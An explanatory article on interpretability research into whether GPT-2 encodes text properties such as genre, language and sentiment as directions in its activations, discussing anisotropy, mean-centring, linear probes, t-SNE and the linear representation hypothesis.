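# Shared structure in GPT-2's activations as evidence that features have directions

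## What it would mean for a feature to have a direction in GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI announced it in February 2019. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of Internet text, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). That training included no labels for genre, language or mood.

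GPT-2 often computes similar numbers for different fantasy stories on its way to a prediction, and the same is true of texts that share a language or a mood. Some researchers take this as evidence that GPT-2 encodes each such property as a *direction*, meaning a shift in those numbers that is the same in every text with the property. If they are right, simple arithmetic could detect a property inside the model or push the model's writing towards it. But texts can produce similar numbers for many reasons, most of which do not involve a direction.

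### From text to activations

Far larger models have replaced GPT-2 in practical use, but researchers kept studying it because anyone can download it and its design resembles that of its successors. Jorgensen (2023) cites this resemblance as the reason for choosing GPT-2 in *Understanding and Controlling the Activations of Language Models*, a master's thesis at Imperial College London.

GPT-2 first cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 50,257. "The sky is" becomes three tokens. Each token gets a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on which token it is and where it stands in the text. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running total that GPT-2 keeps for every token and carries through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the total twice:

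x′ = x + the sum of the attention heads' outputs

x (next layer) = x′ + the output of the MLP

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each token separately. Both can change the stream only by adding to it. After the last layer, GPT-2 turns the final total into a score for each of the 50,257 possible next tokens, then turns the scores into probabilities.

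Here, an *activation* is the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer. Tokens receive information only from tokens before them, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Researchers who want one vector per text usually take the last token's activation or average the activations of all the tokens.

GPT-2 comes in four sizes: small (12 layers, 768 numbers per activation), medium (24 and 1,024), large (36 and 1,280) and XL (48 and 1,600). *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) measures how performance on tasks such as translation and reading comprehension changes with model size. Older papers call the two smallest models 117M and 345M, after parameter counts that OpenAI later said were wrong.

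Before each attention layer and each MLP, LayerNorm takes a copy of the activation, subtracts the mean of its entries, and rescales the result. Jorgensen shows that, apart from a learned adjustment that one can fold into the next step, this puts every vector on a sphere whose radius is the square root of the number of entries, about 28 in GPT-2 small. The next layer therefore receives the direction of the activation but not its length, so a shift of a given size changes that layer's input less when the activation is long than when it is short.

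### Features, directions and three ways to measure them

Jorgensen defines a *feature* as any function from texts to numbers. For example, "fantasy story" is the function that gives 1 for a fantasy story and 0 for anything else. A feature in this sense is a property of the text, which GPT-2 may or may not represent. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead define features as the basic units of a network's own representations, which need not match anything a person has a word for. That may well be the better definition for a full account of a network. But the experiments on genre, language and sentiment start from properties of text that a person can name, so "feature" below means a property of that kind.

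A feature has a direction if its presence moves activations along one line, whatever the rest of the text is about. Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of 768, and that four texts gave these:

| Text | Activation | Activation minus (10, 1) | First number + 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual text about a ship | (8, 2) | (−2, 1) | 12 |
| Factual text about a king | (12, 0) | (2, −1) | 12 |
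| Fantasy story about a ship | (9, 4) | (−1, 3) | 17 |
| Fantasy story about a king | (13, 2) | (3, 1) | 17 |

In this invented model, going from fact to fantasy adds (1, 2) to the activations of the ship text and the king text alike, so fantasy has a direction. If the king text's activation had moved by (2, −1) instead, fantasy would still have changed both activations, but it would not have a direction.

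*Cosine similarity* measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The factual king text and the fantasy ship story differ in both topic and genre, yet their cosine similarity is 108 / (12 × 9.85), or 0.91, because all four activations share a large component. Subtracting the average of the two factual texts, (10, 1), from both activations lowers their similarity to −0.71. Real GPT-2 activations also share such an offset.

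*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. For the four texts, the first component is (2, −1), the difference between kings and ships, which accounts for 80% of the variation. The second is genre, which accounts for the other 20%. PCA uses no labels, so a feature can have a direction and still not appear in a plot of the top components.

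A *linear probe* is a classifier fitted using labels. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In the last column of the table, the weights are 1 and 2, and a threshold of 14.5 separates fantasy from fact without error. Weights of 1 and 3 also work with the same threshold, giving 14 and 12 for the factual texts and 21 and 19 for the stories. So the probe's weights need not match the direction in which the feature moves activations.

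### The additive model

The idea behind the table fits in one line:

x = αf + b + v

Here x is the activation, f is the feature's direction, α is how strongly the text has the feature, b is the offset common to nearly all texts, and v is the contribution of everything else about this text. The activation for the fantasy story about a ship is 1 × (1, 2) + (10, 1) + (−2, 1) = (9, 4).

The equation alone is almost empty, since any vector equals any other vector plus some remainder. It becomes a claim about GPT-2 only if f is the same for every text and v has no systematic connection with the feature. Jorgensen uses a version where α is always 1 and the remainders scatter independently around zero. The average activation over many fantasy stories then tends towards f + b, the average over ordinary text tends towards b, and subtracting the second from the first leaves f. In the table, the stories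 average (11, 3), and subtracting (10, 1) recovers (1, 2).

If the model holds, texts that share a feature should be less similar than one might think. With the offset removed, the two fantasy stories in the table have a cosine similarity of exactly 0, because the difference in their topics cancels the similarity due to their shared genre. More realistically, suppose that v is three times as long as f and that the remainders of different texts are unrelated, so that in a space of many dimensions they lie nearly at right angles to one another and to f. Two texts with the feature will then have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but the average of 200 such texts will have a similarity of about 0.98 with f, since the remainders mostly cancel. Low similarity between individual texts is therefore no evidence against a direction. A stable average is also weaker evidence for a direction than it looks,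 because averages are stable whenever the texts have anything in common.

If a feature has a direction f, GPT-2's activations on two texts that differ only in that feature should differ by a multiple of f. The differences from all such pairs should therefore be parallel.

Real collections of text break the condition on v most easily. Sports stories are all about sport, but they are also all stories, so their average contains both features. Jorgensen points to the same problem in work on image generators, where smiling was correlated with being female in a set of celebrity photographs, so the resulting "smile" vector also made faces more feminine. His remedy is to subtract the average of a broader set of stories instead of the average of ordinary text. This removes the unwanted feature only if the broader set has it to the same degree.

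### Four claims of rising strength

Papers on this subject often don't distinguish between several claims that need different evidence. The weakest claim is that texts which share a feature have similar activations. Jorgensen's thesis states this as its Claim 1, that there are similarities across inputs in how models like GPT-2 represent some human-interpretable features. He supports this with a series of experiments in which activations form groups by language, genre and similar features.

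Activations that share a feature can form a group without the feature having a direction. For example, if the activations with a feature sit near (0, 0) and the others sit at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the first set forms a tight group, but no threshold on a weighted sum of the coordinates separates it from the others. Jorgensen notes that his plots give evidence of some grouping by distance but not of what kind, and he mentions a rival proposal that features correspond to regions of the space. He states separately, as Hypothesis 2 of his thesis, that features are directions in the residual stream. He argues for this hypothesis briefly and assumes it from then on.

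A stronger claim is that some direction separates texts with the feature from texts without it. Linear probes test this, but they succeed too easily when there are few texts. With 768 weights and a threshold, a probe can separate almost any 769 activations under any labelling, even a random one, so only its accuracy on texts outside its training set is evidence for the claim. Even then, the result shows only that the information is present in the activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations, and they urge care about what to conclude from its presence alone.

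A stronger requirement is that a feature keeps the same direction across different inputs. A direction that separates fantasy stories from sports stories might reflect mentions of dragons and footballs, and fail on a fantasy film review. Jorgensen concedes that his averaging method needs this stronger assumption. He thinks his results support it for GPT-2 and leaves open whether it holds for larger models. He does not assume that directions stay fixed from one layer to the next.

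The strongest claim is that GPT-2 uses the direction when it predicts the next token. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) criticize the literature for conflating this claim with the ones before it. They distinguish the *formation* of a representation, the path from text to activation, from its *use*, the path from activation to output. A probe gives evidence only about formation, because a direction could separate two sets of texts perfectly and still have no effect on GPT-2's output. To study use, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes as it would if the text itself had changed. They can replace the component along the direction with its value from another text (patching), remove it (ablation) or add more of it (steering).

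### From word analogies to a hypothesis

Barez and colleagues trace the search for geometry inside language networks back at least to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the internal states of a small recurrent network (one that processes a sentence word by word) and followed their path through the sentence. The example that made directions famous came from Tomas Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. Using word vectors from a recurrent network, they found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". One fixed vector seemed to lead from male words to female ones.

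It was less clear how far such arithmetic generalised. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a later, larger one.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, gave the idea its modern form and popularised the name *linear representation hypothesis* for the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The paper also addressed the objection that there are many more features than the few hundred numbers in an activation. As Bereska and Gavves describe the experiment, a tiny network had to compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then rebuild the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored more features than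 h had entries by giving them directions that were almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues called this *superposition*.

GPT-2's activation space can hold many more nearly orthogonal directions than it has dimensions. Jorgensen cites a geometric bound by which the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL can hold at least 3,000 directions with pairwise cosine similarities below 0.1, and about 10¹⁴ with similarities below 0.2. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the same formula gives roughly six million at 0.2. Because these directions are not exactly orthogonal, measuring one feature also picks up a little of the others, an effect called interference.

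Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the name in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The name covered at least two claims, which they credit Smith (2024) with distinguishing. The *strong* form is that all features a network uses are directions, and the *weak* form is that some are.

The strong form is easy to test because a single counterexample refutes it, and researchers have found several. Some recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric layers, and GPT-2 small arranges the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute because it claims only that some features are directions, and finding a feature that isn't one doesn't contradict that. Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. Testing a claim requires specifying the model, the layer, the definition of the feature, the dataset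 and how much error to tolerate.

Each of these can change the conclusion. The two analogy tests used the same GloVe vectors but different datasets. The survey's best example of how the definition of the feature matters is a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that had to tell black pieces from white ones reached 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead had to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. From the first result alone, researchers would have concluded that the board had no linear representation.

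The claim that GPT-2 represents genre as a direction is not testable until it specifies details such as the layer, the stories and the error rate, as in "At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a weighted sum of the last token's activation separates these fantasy stories from those sports stories with at most 5% errors." This precision makes the claim much less general. A hypothesis about language models becomes a long list of small hypotheses, and Lee and colleagues admit that nobody can yet explain why some are true and others false. They report one clue, which is that a relation such as country to capital tends to be linear when the two names often occur together in the training data, while rarer pairings such as company to chief executive tend not to be.

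### The argument from architecture

Is there a reason to expect directions before looking at any data? Jorgensen thinks so, and his reason lies in the attention heads. The output of a head for token i is

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where j runs over token i and the tokens before it, Aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to token j, and W is a fixed matrix. Hold the attention weights still and this is a linear map. Applied to the additive model it gives

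W(αf + b + v) = αWf + Wb + Wv

The feature enters along f and leaves along Wf, at a strength still proportional to α, without interference from the rest of the text. A head can therefore treat a feature the same way in every context if the feature has a direction. The MLPs are not linear, and Jorgensen grants that the argument is much weaker for them. But he argues that they take their input from the same residual stream, so they have to work with whatever format suits the attention heads.

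GPT-2 computes the attention weights from the same activations, so they are not actually fixed. Adding f to a token can change how much attention it receives as well as what it passes on. According to Lee and colleagues, the existing proofs that training encourages linear structure apply only to the last layer, just before the scores for the next token, whereas experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

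The linearity of attention shows that directions are a convenient format for GPT-2, but not that they are the only convenient one. A matrix sends lines to lines, planes to planes, and circles to ellipses (unless it flattens them). For example, take four points on a circle, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A matrix that doubles the first coordinate sends them to (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1), which still form a ring in the same order. An attention head can therefore carry a feature stored as a ring as faithfully as one stored along a line.

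Linear probes can also succeed on a feature that has no single direction. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, and a probe computes seven weighted sums, one per day, using that day's position as the weights, the largest sum will always belong to the right day. Taken literally, Lee and colleagues' definition of formation therefore counts the day of the week as linearly represented, although they list that same circle among the counterexamples. The definition requires only that weighted sums can recover the feature. To have a direction in the additive model, a feature needs a single f, with α measuring how much of it is present, and moving along a single f cannot lead from Monday through to Sunday and back to Monday.

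## How similar GPT-2's activations are for unrelated texts

In GPT-2, even unrelated texts have activations with high cosine similarity. Similar activations for two fantasy stories are therefore evidence of shared structure only if they are more similar than the activations of unrelated texts. The same applies to texts that share a language or sentiment.

### The baseline in GPT-2

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, averaged the cosine similarity between the activations of 1,000 random word occurrences from a collection of sentences. If activations pointed in all directions equally often, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 small it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. This unevenness is called *anisotropy*. Ethayarajh describes the activations as lying in a narrow cone, though the cone is narrow only near the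 last layer, since two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6 are 53 degrees apart. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) also averages over 1,000 random words, and reports far more anisotropy in GPT-2 than in BERT, which uses the words on both sides of each token.

Ethayarajh compared each word's activation with the average for its sentence, over 500 sentences. In GPT-2, this similarity was hardly higher than the baseline for random words, even though words in the same sentence share a context. In BERT, it exceeded the baseline by more than 0.20 in almost every layer. GPT-2 uses context to predict text, so its activations must contain information about context that this measure doesn't capture.

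Ethayarajh studied only the smallest GPT-2. Jorgensen repeated the measurement on all four sizes, using text from an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and included the outputs of the attention layers and the MLPs. The residual stream had a positive average similarity at every layer of every model. In GPT-2 large and XL it started small and grew over the first few layers, and in all four models it rose again near the end. The attention outputs also had a non-zero average similarity at every layer, but it was lower than the residual stream's. The MLP outputs had some average similarity in the penultimate layer.

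The residual stream could have a larger offset than the layers that feed it just because it adds up their outputs. Suppose ten layers each add a vector of squared length 1. A constant part, the same for every text and layer, contributes 0.1 of that, and a part unrelated across texts and layers contributes the other 0.9. Two texts then have a cosine similarity of 0.1 at the output of any one layer. In the total, the constant parts add up to a squared length of 10² × 0.1 = 10, while the unrelated parts reach only 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the similarity is 10/19, or about 0.53. This assumes the constant parts of different layers point the same way, and Jorgensen's averages do not show whether they do.

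It's less clear why training produces an offset. Jorgensen cites a theory by Gao and colleagues that attributes it to rare tokens, in combination with LayerNorm and the use of one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the end. But he points out that the theory covers only the initial token vectors, not the growth of anisotropy in later layers. The offset is not unique to GPT-2, since *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) reports non-zero average activations in a range of other open models.

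### What the offset does to a comparison

Suppose that every text's activation has a squared length of 100, with 60 from the offset, 5 from the text's feature (its genre, say) and 35 from everything else. Suppose also that every text has the same offset, that texts of the same genre have the same feature vector, and that all other pairs of parts are at right angles, whether they come from the same text or from different texts.

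| Pair of texts | Raw cosine similarity | After mean-centring |
|---|---|---|
| Different genres | 60/100 = 0.60 | 0/40 = 0 |
| Same genre | 65/100 = 0.65 | 5/40 = 0.125 |

*Mean-centring* means subtracting the offset from each activation before comparing them. Researchers also use it to extract a feature's direction, but here it only corrects the comparison. If two stories have a raw similarity of 0.65, 0.60 of it has nothing to do with the stories, so the raw figure overstates how much they share.

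Ethayarajh instead corrected for anisotropy by subtracting the baseline similarity from the measured one, which gives 0.05 in the example. If the offset's squared length grew from 60 to 960 and nothing else changed, the raw similarities would be 0.960 and 0.965, and the difference would shrink to 0.005. The similarities after mean-centring would still be 0 and 0.125. In GPT-2's last layers, where the baseline is close to 1, a feature may therefore make only a tiny difference to raw similarity even if it is as strong as one that is easy to see in the middle layers.

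The result of mean-centring depends on which texts supply the average. If the collection is half fantasy and half sport, its average contains half of each genre's feature vector. Subtracting this average leaves half the difference between the two vectors, with opposite signs for the two genres. Two fantasy stories then have a similarity of 2.5/37.5, or 0.067, while a fantasy story and a sports story have a similarity of −0.067. The negative value results from centring on a collection with only two genres, and doesn't mean that GPT-2 represents fantasy and sport as opposites.

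### One offset or two

A single offset may be too simple a description of GPT-2's activations. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that activations form isolated clusters and that the directions within a cluster are spread evenly. In Jorgensen's account of their experiments, two clusters describe the activations of GPT-2 small well. When the researchers subtracted each cluster's average from its activations, the average similarity within a cluster fell to about 0 in most layers.

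The fall to 0 is limited evidence about how the activations are arranged, because centring makes the vectors add up to zero. If n vectors of equal length add up to zero, their average pairwise cosine similarity is exactly −1/(n − 1), however they are arranged. For 1,000 vectors, that is about −0.001. The experiment does show that GPT-2 small needs two averages.

*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) contradicts the stronger claim that directions within a cluster are evenly spread. It also sorts activations into clusters and centres each one, but finds that BERT's become almost isotropic while GPT-2's are "still far from being isotropic". The suggested reason for the disagreement is that Cai and colleagues measured isotropy by cosine similarity. This is plausible because a long, thin cloud of points centred on zero has an average cosine similarity near 0, even though its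 directions are very unevenly spread. Pairs at the same end (close to 1) cancel pairs at opposite ends (close to −1).

### Three coordinates and the first token

GPT-2's activations seem to form a long, thin cloud. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) split the cosine similarity between two activations u and v into one contribution per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|), and averaged each contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layer 12 of GPT-2 small, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 76% of the average similarity, and three accounted for 97%. In layer 11, three coordinates accounted for 81%, in nearly equal shares.

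A coordinate with a large constant value would raise every similarity by about the same amount without changing the ranking of pairs. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the three coordinates and recomputed every similarity. The new values explained only 35% of the variance in the old ones at layer 11, and only 23% at layer 12. So in the last layers these coordinates largely determine which pairs look most alike, as well as how high the similarities are, even though they matter much less to GPT-2's output. Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting any one of the dominant coordinates to zero in the final layer barely changed the predicted probabilities.

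Mean-centring doesn't always solve this. If one centred coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 and the other 767 have standard deviations of 1, that coordinate still contributes 2,500 of the average squared length of 3,267. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend *standardisation*, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. They compared several corrections by how well the resulting word similarities matched human ratings. Standardisation helped in GPT-2. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in GPT-2's final layer, where one to three coordinates still determined which words looked similar.

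The dominant coordinates track a token's position, among other things. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two texts had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. A first token's activation cannot reflect the text after it. Researchers have since found very large activations at the first token in many models of this type.

First tokens might also account for the smaller of the two clusters in GPT-2 small. Jorgensen reports that the clusters do not correspond to different sets of tokens, and that a token from the smaller cluster often appears in the larger one in another context. One would expect this if the smaller cluster consisted of first tokens, but it isn't proof.

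The first token can distort the result when a text is represented by the average of all its tokens. In an average over ten tokens, a vector thirty times as long as each of the others outweighs the other nine combined. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found this problem in newer models in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. Averages over all tokens had a similarity of about 1.000 for practically any two words, including random ones, until the first token was left out. Ethayarajh's comparison within sentences may have the same problem, because it averages over every word in the sentence.

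### Why any 600 texts separate

Cosine similarity can make unrelated texts look alike. A linear probe can instead suggest a meaningful difference where there is none, because it can separate almost any 769 activations of GPT-2 small, whatever their labels.

To see why, give each of the 769 a label of 1 or −1. To reproduce the labels exactly, a probe needs weights w and a constant c with

w · x + c = label

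for every activation x. That makes 769 linear equations in 769 unknowns, namely 768 weights and the constant. If the points are in *general position*, which here means that they do not all lie on one hyperplane (the counterpart of a plane in a space of many dimensions), the equations always have a solution. With 600 texts there are more unknowns than equations, so there are infinitely many solutions, even if the labels come from coin tosses.

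A linear probe can always separate up to 769 points in general position in 768 dimensions, however they are labelled, and it can often separate many more. A counting formula published by Thomas Cover in 1965 implies that half of all labellings of 1,538 such points are separable. For GPT-2 XL, the corresponding numbers are 1,601 and 3,202. Reducing the activations to ten principal components before fitting the probe lowers the guaranteed number to 11, which makes a perfect separation of 600 texts much more impressive.

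Chance also inflates the accuracy of simpler methods. Suppose we split 600 unrelated texts into random halves, subtract one half's average activation from the other's, and classify each text by its position along the resulting direction. If the activations scatter evenly over all 768 dimensions, the expected accuracy on those same 600 texts is Φ(√(768/600)), or about 87%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracy is this high, even though the halves were chosen at random, because each text contributed to the average of its own half. Real activations scatter less evenly, which lowers the figure. With the equivalent of 100 dimensions, it would be about 66%.

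Testing on *held-out texts*, which play no part in choosing the direction, removes this advantage. If the labels were coin tosses, both the probe and the difference of averages would score about 50% on these texts. *Shuffled labels* provide a baseline for any other measure. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, repeats the whole analysis each time and checks how often the shuffled data give a result as strong as the real one.

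Testing a probe on held-out texts is not enough if the training and test sets share something besides the feature. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* for this situation in 2019. They gave each word a random label and kept that label for every occurrence of the word. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can predict them in new sentences only by memorising which label goes with which word. A probe that does almost as well on the control task as on the real task may be memorising words in both. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*. A researcher could adapt the method to whole texts by assigning random labels to the prompts that generated them. If 600 stories came from 20 prompts, all the stories from one prompt would get the same label, and every prompt would have stories in both the training and the test set.

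### Untrained models as a control

A similarity that passes these tests might still owe nothing to what the model learned. Two fantasy stories both contain words like "dragon", and even a network with random weights turns similar inputs into somewhat similar activations. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model shows how much similarity comes from the words and the architecture alone. (The same control matters for directions found by sparse autoencoders.)

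Cárdenas Piepereit made such a comparison using 12 pairs of concepts that are related in topic but whose words look different. In trained versions of Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B, two models with GPT-2's left-to-right design, the related pairs were significantly more similar than chance at all five layers tested. In untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, a model with a different design, none of the 20 tests on these pairs and 12 pairs of synonyms was significant. This suggests that the similarity of related words comes from training, at least in Qwen2.

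The evidence is thin, however. With only 12 pairs of each kind, a test could easily miss a weak similarity in the untrained models. Cárdenas Piepereit worked alone, did not test GPT-2, and discloses that AI agents ran the experiments, did the statistics and drafted the text. In the trained models, synonyms gave much weaker results than related pairs. Only Mistral showed a significant similarity between synonyms at every layer. At layer 8 of Phi-3-mini, synonyms had an average similarity of 0.689, below the baseline of 0.805 for random pairings. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that in most of these models the similarity reflects which words occur together in the training data more than what the words mean.

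Large coordinates can also make an untrained control misleading. Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2 with FLAN-T5 using CKA, which measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one model match those in the other. In the middle layers, CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 to 0.82 for the untrained ones, which would suggest that training made the models less similar. A measure based only on which inputs are nearest neighbours was instead higher for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06). Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the discrepancy to a few coordinates with very large values, which affect CKA more than they affect a rank-based measure like the nearest-neighbour one.

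### Cosine similarity depends on the coordinates

Standardising GPT-2's activations can change their cosine similarities without changing which sets of texts a hyperplane can separate. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Halving a probe's first weight cancels the doubling, so every text gets the same score as before. In general, if every activation x becomes Ax + t for an invertible matrix A, replacing a probe's weights w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw and adjusting its threshold keeps the classification of every text the same.

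In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) classify the quantities that researchers report by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. The number of dimensions spanned by a set of centred activations stays the same under any invertible linear map. Cosine similarity between two directions stays the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and the length of a vector changes even under rescaling. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in what they count as the same representation.

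This matters when researchers compare a probe with a mean-difference direction. If both are (1, 1), their cosine similarity is 1. Doubling the first coordinate changes the mean difference to (2, 1) and the equivalent probe weights to (0.5, 1), so the similarity falls to 0.8, although the model and the texts are the same. Yao and colleagues object to treating the two as the same kind of thing just because both are lists of numbers of the same length.

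Some changes of coordinates inside the model don't affect its output. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, so stretching all the queries along one direction and shrinking all the keys along it to match leaves every score unchanged. Yao and colleagues therefore argue that cosine similarities among queries, or among keys, are not properties of the function the model computes. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it is no objection to comparing activations there, but it also doesn't establish that the ordinary cosine is the right measure for them.

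In 2024, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a principled choice of inner product, which they called the *causal inner product*. They replaced the ordinary product u · v with uᵀMv, choosing the matrix M so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, are at right angles. According to Lee and colleagues, this unifies three versions of the hypothesis: that all word pairs for a concept differ within one shared subspace, that a probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues found the predicted right angles in LLaMA-2 7B.

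Those right angles turned out to be weak evidence. Lee and colleagues report the objection that random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and that *whitening*, a change of coordinates that equalises the variance in all directions, can make concept vectors nearly orthogonal even when the concepts are not independent. The theory applies only to the last layer, so it doesn't establish which inner product to use in GPT-2's middle layers.

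Researchers can avoid choosing an inner product by using only measures that no invertible linear map changes, but they then need more texts than GPT-2 has dimensions. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Simon Kornblith and colleagues that, when a model has at least as many dimensions as there are texts, such a measure cannot distinguish one set of linearly independent activations from another. With 600 texts in 768 dimensions, some invertible map carries any such set exactly onto any other, for much the same reason that a hyperplane can separate the texts under any labelling.

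## Arithmetic prompts, languages and questions that form groups

Jorgensen gave GPT-2 sets of texts that shared an arithmetic operation, a language, a question or the answer to a question, and found that their activations usually formed groups. The cause is harder to determine, because texts that share a feature usually also share words, and a few shared tokens at the end of a prompt can be enough to produce a group.

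### Three tools for finding groups

A *singular-value curve* shows how varied a set of activations is. Jorgensen normalises the activations of all the texts at one layer, stacks them as the rows of a matrix X and computes the singular values of XᵀX. Each singular value corresponds to one of a set of perpendicular directions and equals the sum of the activations' squared components along that direction. If 600 activations of length 1 all point the same way, one singular value is 600 and the rest are 0. If they are all at right angles, 600 singular values are 1. A steep curve means a few directions account for most of the activations. Jorgensen takes this as a sign that the shared feature predicts the activations well.

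A steep curve is weak evidence about whether the feature has a direction. In the additive model, a feature that all the texts share adds the same vector f to every activation, just as the offset b does. Together, f and b account for roughly one large singular value, and the rest of the curve depends on how much the remainders v vary. The curve also doesn't show where the directions point. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same singular values as (0, 1) and (0, −1).

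*PCA reconstruction* compares two sets of texts. Jorgensen finds the k directions with the largest singular values for a target set, then projects each activation x from a comparison set onto the space they span. If x̂ is the projection, then

|x|² = |x̂|² + |x − x̂|²

Jorgensen's thesis defines "reconstruction accuracy" as |x − x̂| / |x|, which is an error fraction. It is 0 if the projection reproduces x perfectly and 1 if it captures none of it. But he interprets high values as similarity, so his plots presumably show something like 1 − |x − x̂| / |x| or |x̂| / |x|. An activation with an error of 0.6 scores 0.4 on the first measure and 0.8 on the second.

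None of the listed steps subtracts the average activation, so the main component largely follows the offset. In the invented example with two factual texts and two fantasy stories, the main component of the fantasy stories is about (0.97, 0.24), almost parallel to their average, (11, 3). It captures over 99.9% of the length of the factual text about a ship, but only 98.6% of the length of the fantasy story about a ship. By this measure, the factual text resembles the fantasy stories more than one of those stories does. With a single component, |x̂| / |x| is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between x and that component, so it has the same problems as raw cosine similarity.

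*t-SNE* draws each activation as a point on a page and tries to keep neighbours together. It computes a similarity p for each pair of activations and a similarity q for the corresponding pair of points, scaled so that each set of similarities adds up to 1. It then moves the points to reduce

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q)

A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, which is close in activation space but far apart on the page, adds 0.23 to the sum. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, which is far apart in activation space but close on the page, adds −0.02. It is penalized only indirectly, because it leaves less similarity for other pairs. t-SNE therefore keeps close pairs together more reliably than it keeps distant pairs apart.

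t-SNE's perplexity setting fixes roughly how many neighbours count for each point. To reach that number, t-SNE uses a finer scale where activations are dense and a coarser one where they are sparse, so a tiny difference between nearly identical texts can look as large as a big difference between dissimilar ones.

The offset doesn't affect a t-SNE plot based on ordinary distances, because it cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. But t-SNE doesn't preserve directions, so shifts that are parallel in activation space may not be parallel in the plot. Jorgensen begins his chapter on directions by noting that the grouping experiments did not show how GPT-2 represents features.

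### Repeated letters

The most tightly controlled experiment asks GPT-2 to repeat three letters. A prompt gives an instruction such as "Repeat the string 'c k f'" and then the first two letters, "c k", so the correct next token is "f". All four sizes of GPT-2 got this right. Jorgensen varied the first two letters and plotted separate datasets for different third letters. (The legend lists five of these datasets, although the caption mentions six.)

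At layer 8 of GPT-2 large, the activations of the last token formed 26 groups, one for each letter that could end the prompt. These groups then began to split by the letter that GPT-2 had to produce. By layer 24 of 36, the activations formed one large group for each output letter, and each large group contained 26 smaller groups, one for each last letter of the prompt.

The last token alone explains the 26 early groups. The later groups follow the answer, and prompts with different answers have the same template and the same range of last letters, so neither the template nor the last letter can explain those groups. GPT-2 must have moved information about the third letter from earlier in the prompt to the last token.

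At the last layer, groups like these are almost inevitable. GPT-2 scores each possible next token t by computing wₜ · z, where z is the last activation after a final LayerNorm and wₜ is a fixed vector for that token. If GPT-2 prefers "f" to "a", then

(w_f − w_a) · z > 0

and if it prefers "a", the sign is reversed. A hyperplane therefore separates all the prompts that GPT-2 completes with "f" from all those it completes with "a". This follows from the architecture and would be true of any model that scores tokens this way. The new information in the experiment is that the groups appear a third of the way before the end.

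The same prompts could be used to test directly for a direction. If the output letter has one, changing the third letter from "f" to "u" should shift the last activation by about the same vector whatever the first two letters are. Jorgensen doesn't report this comparison, and it can't be made from the t-SNE plots.

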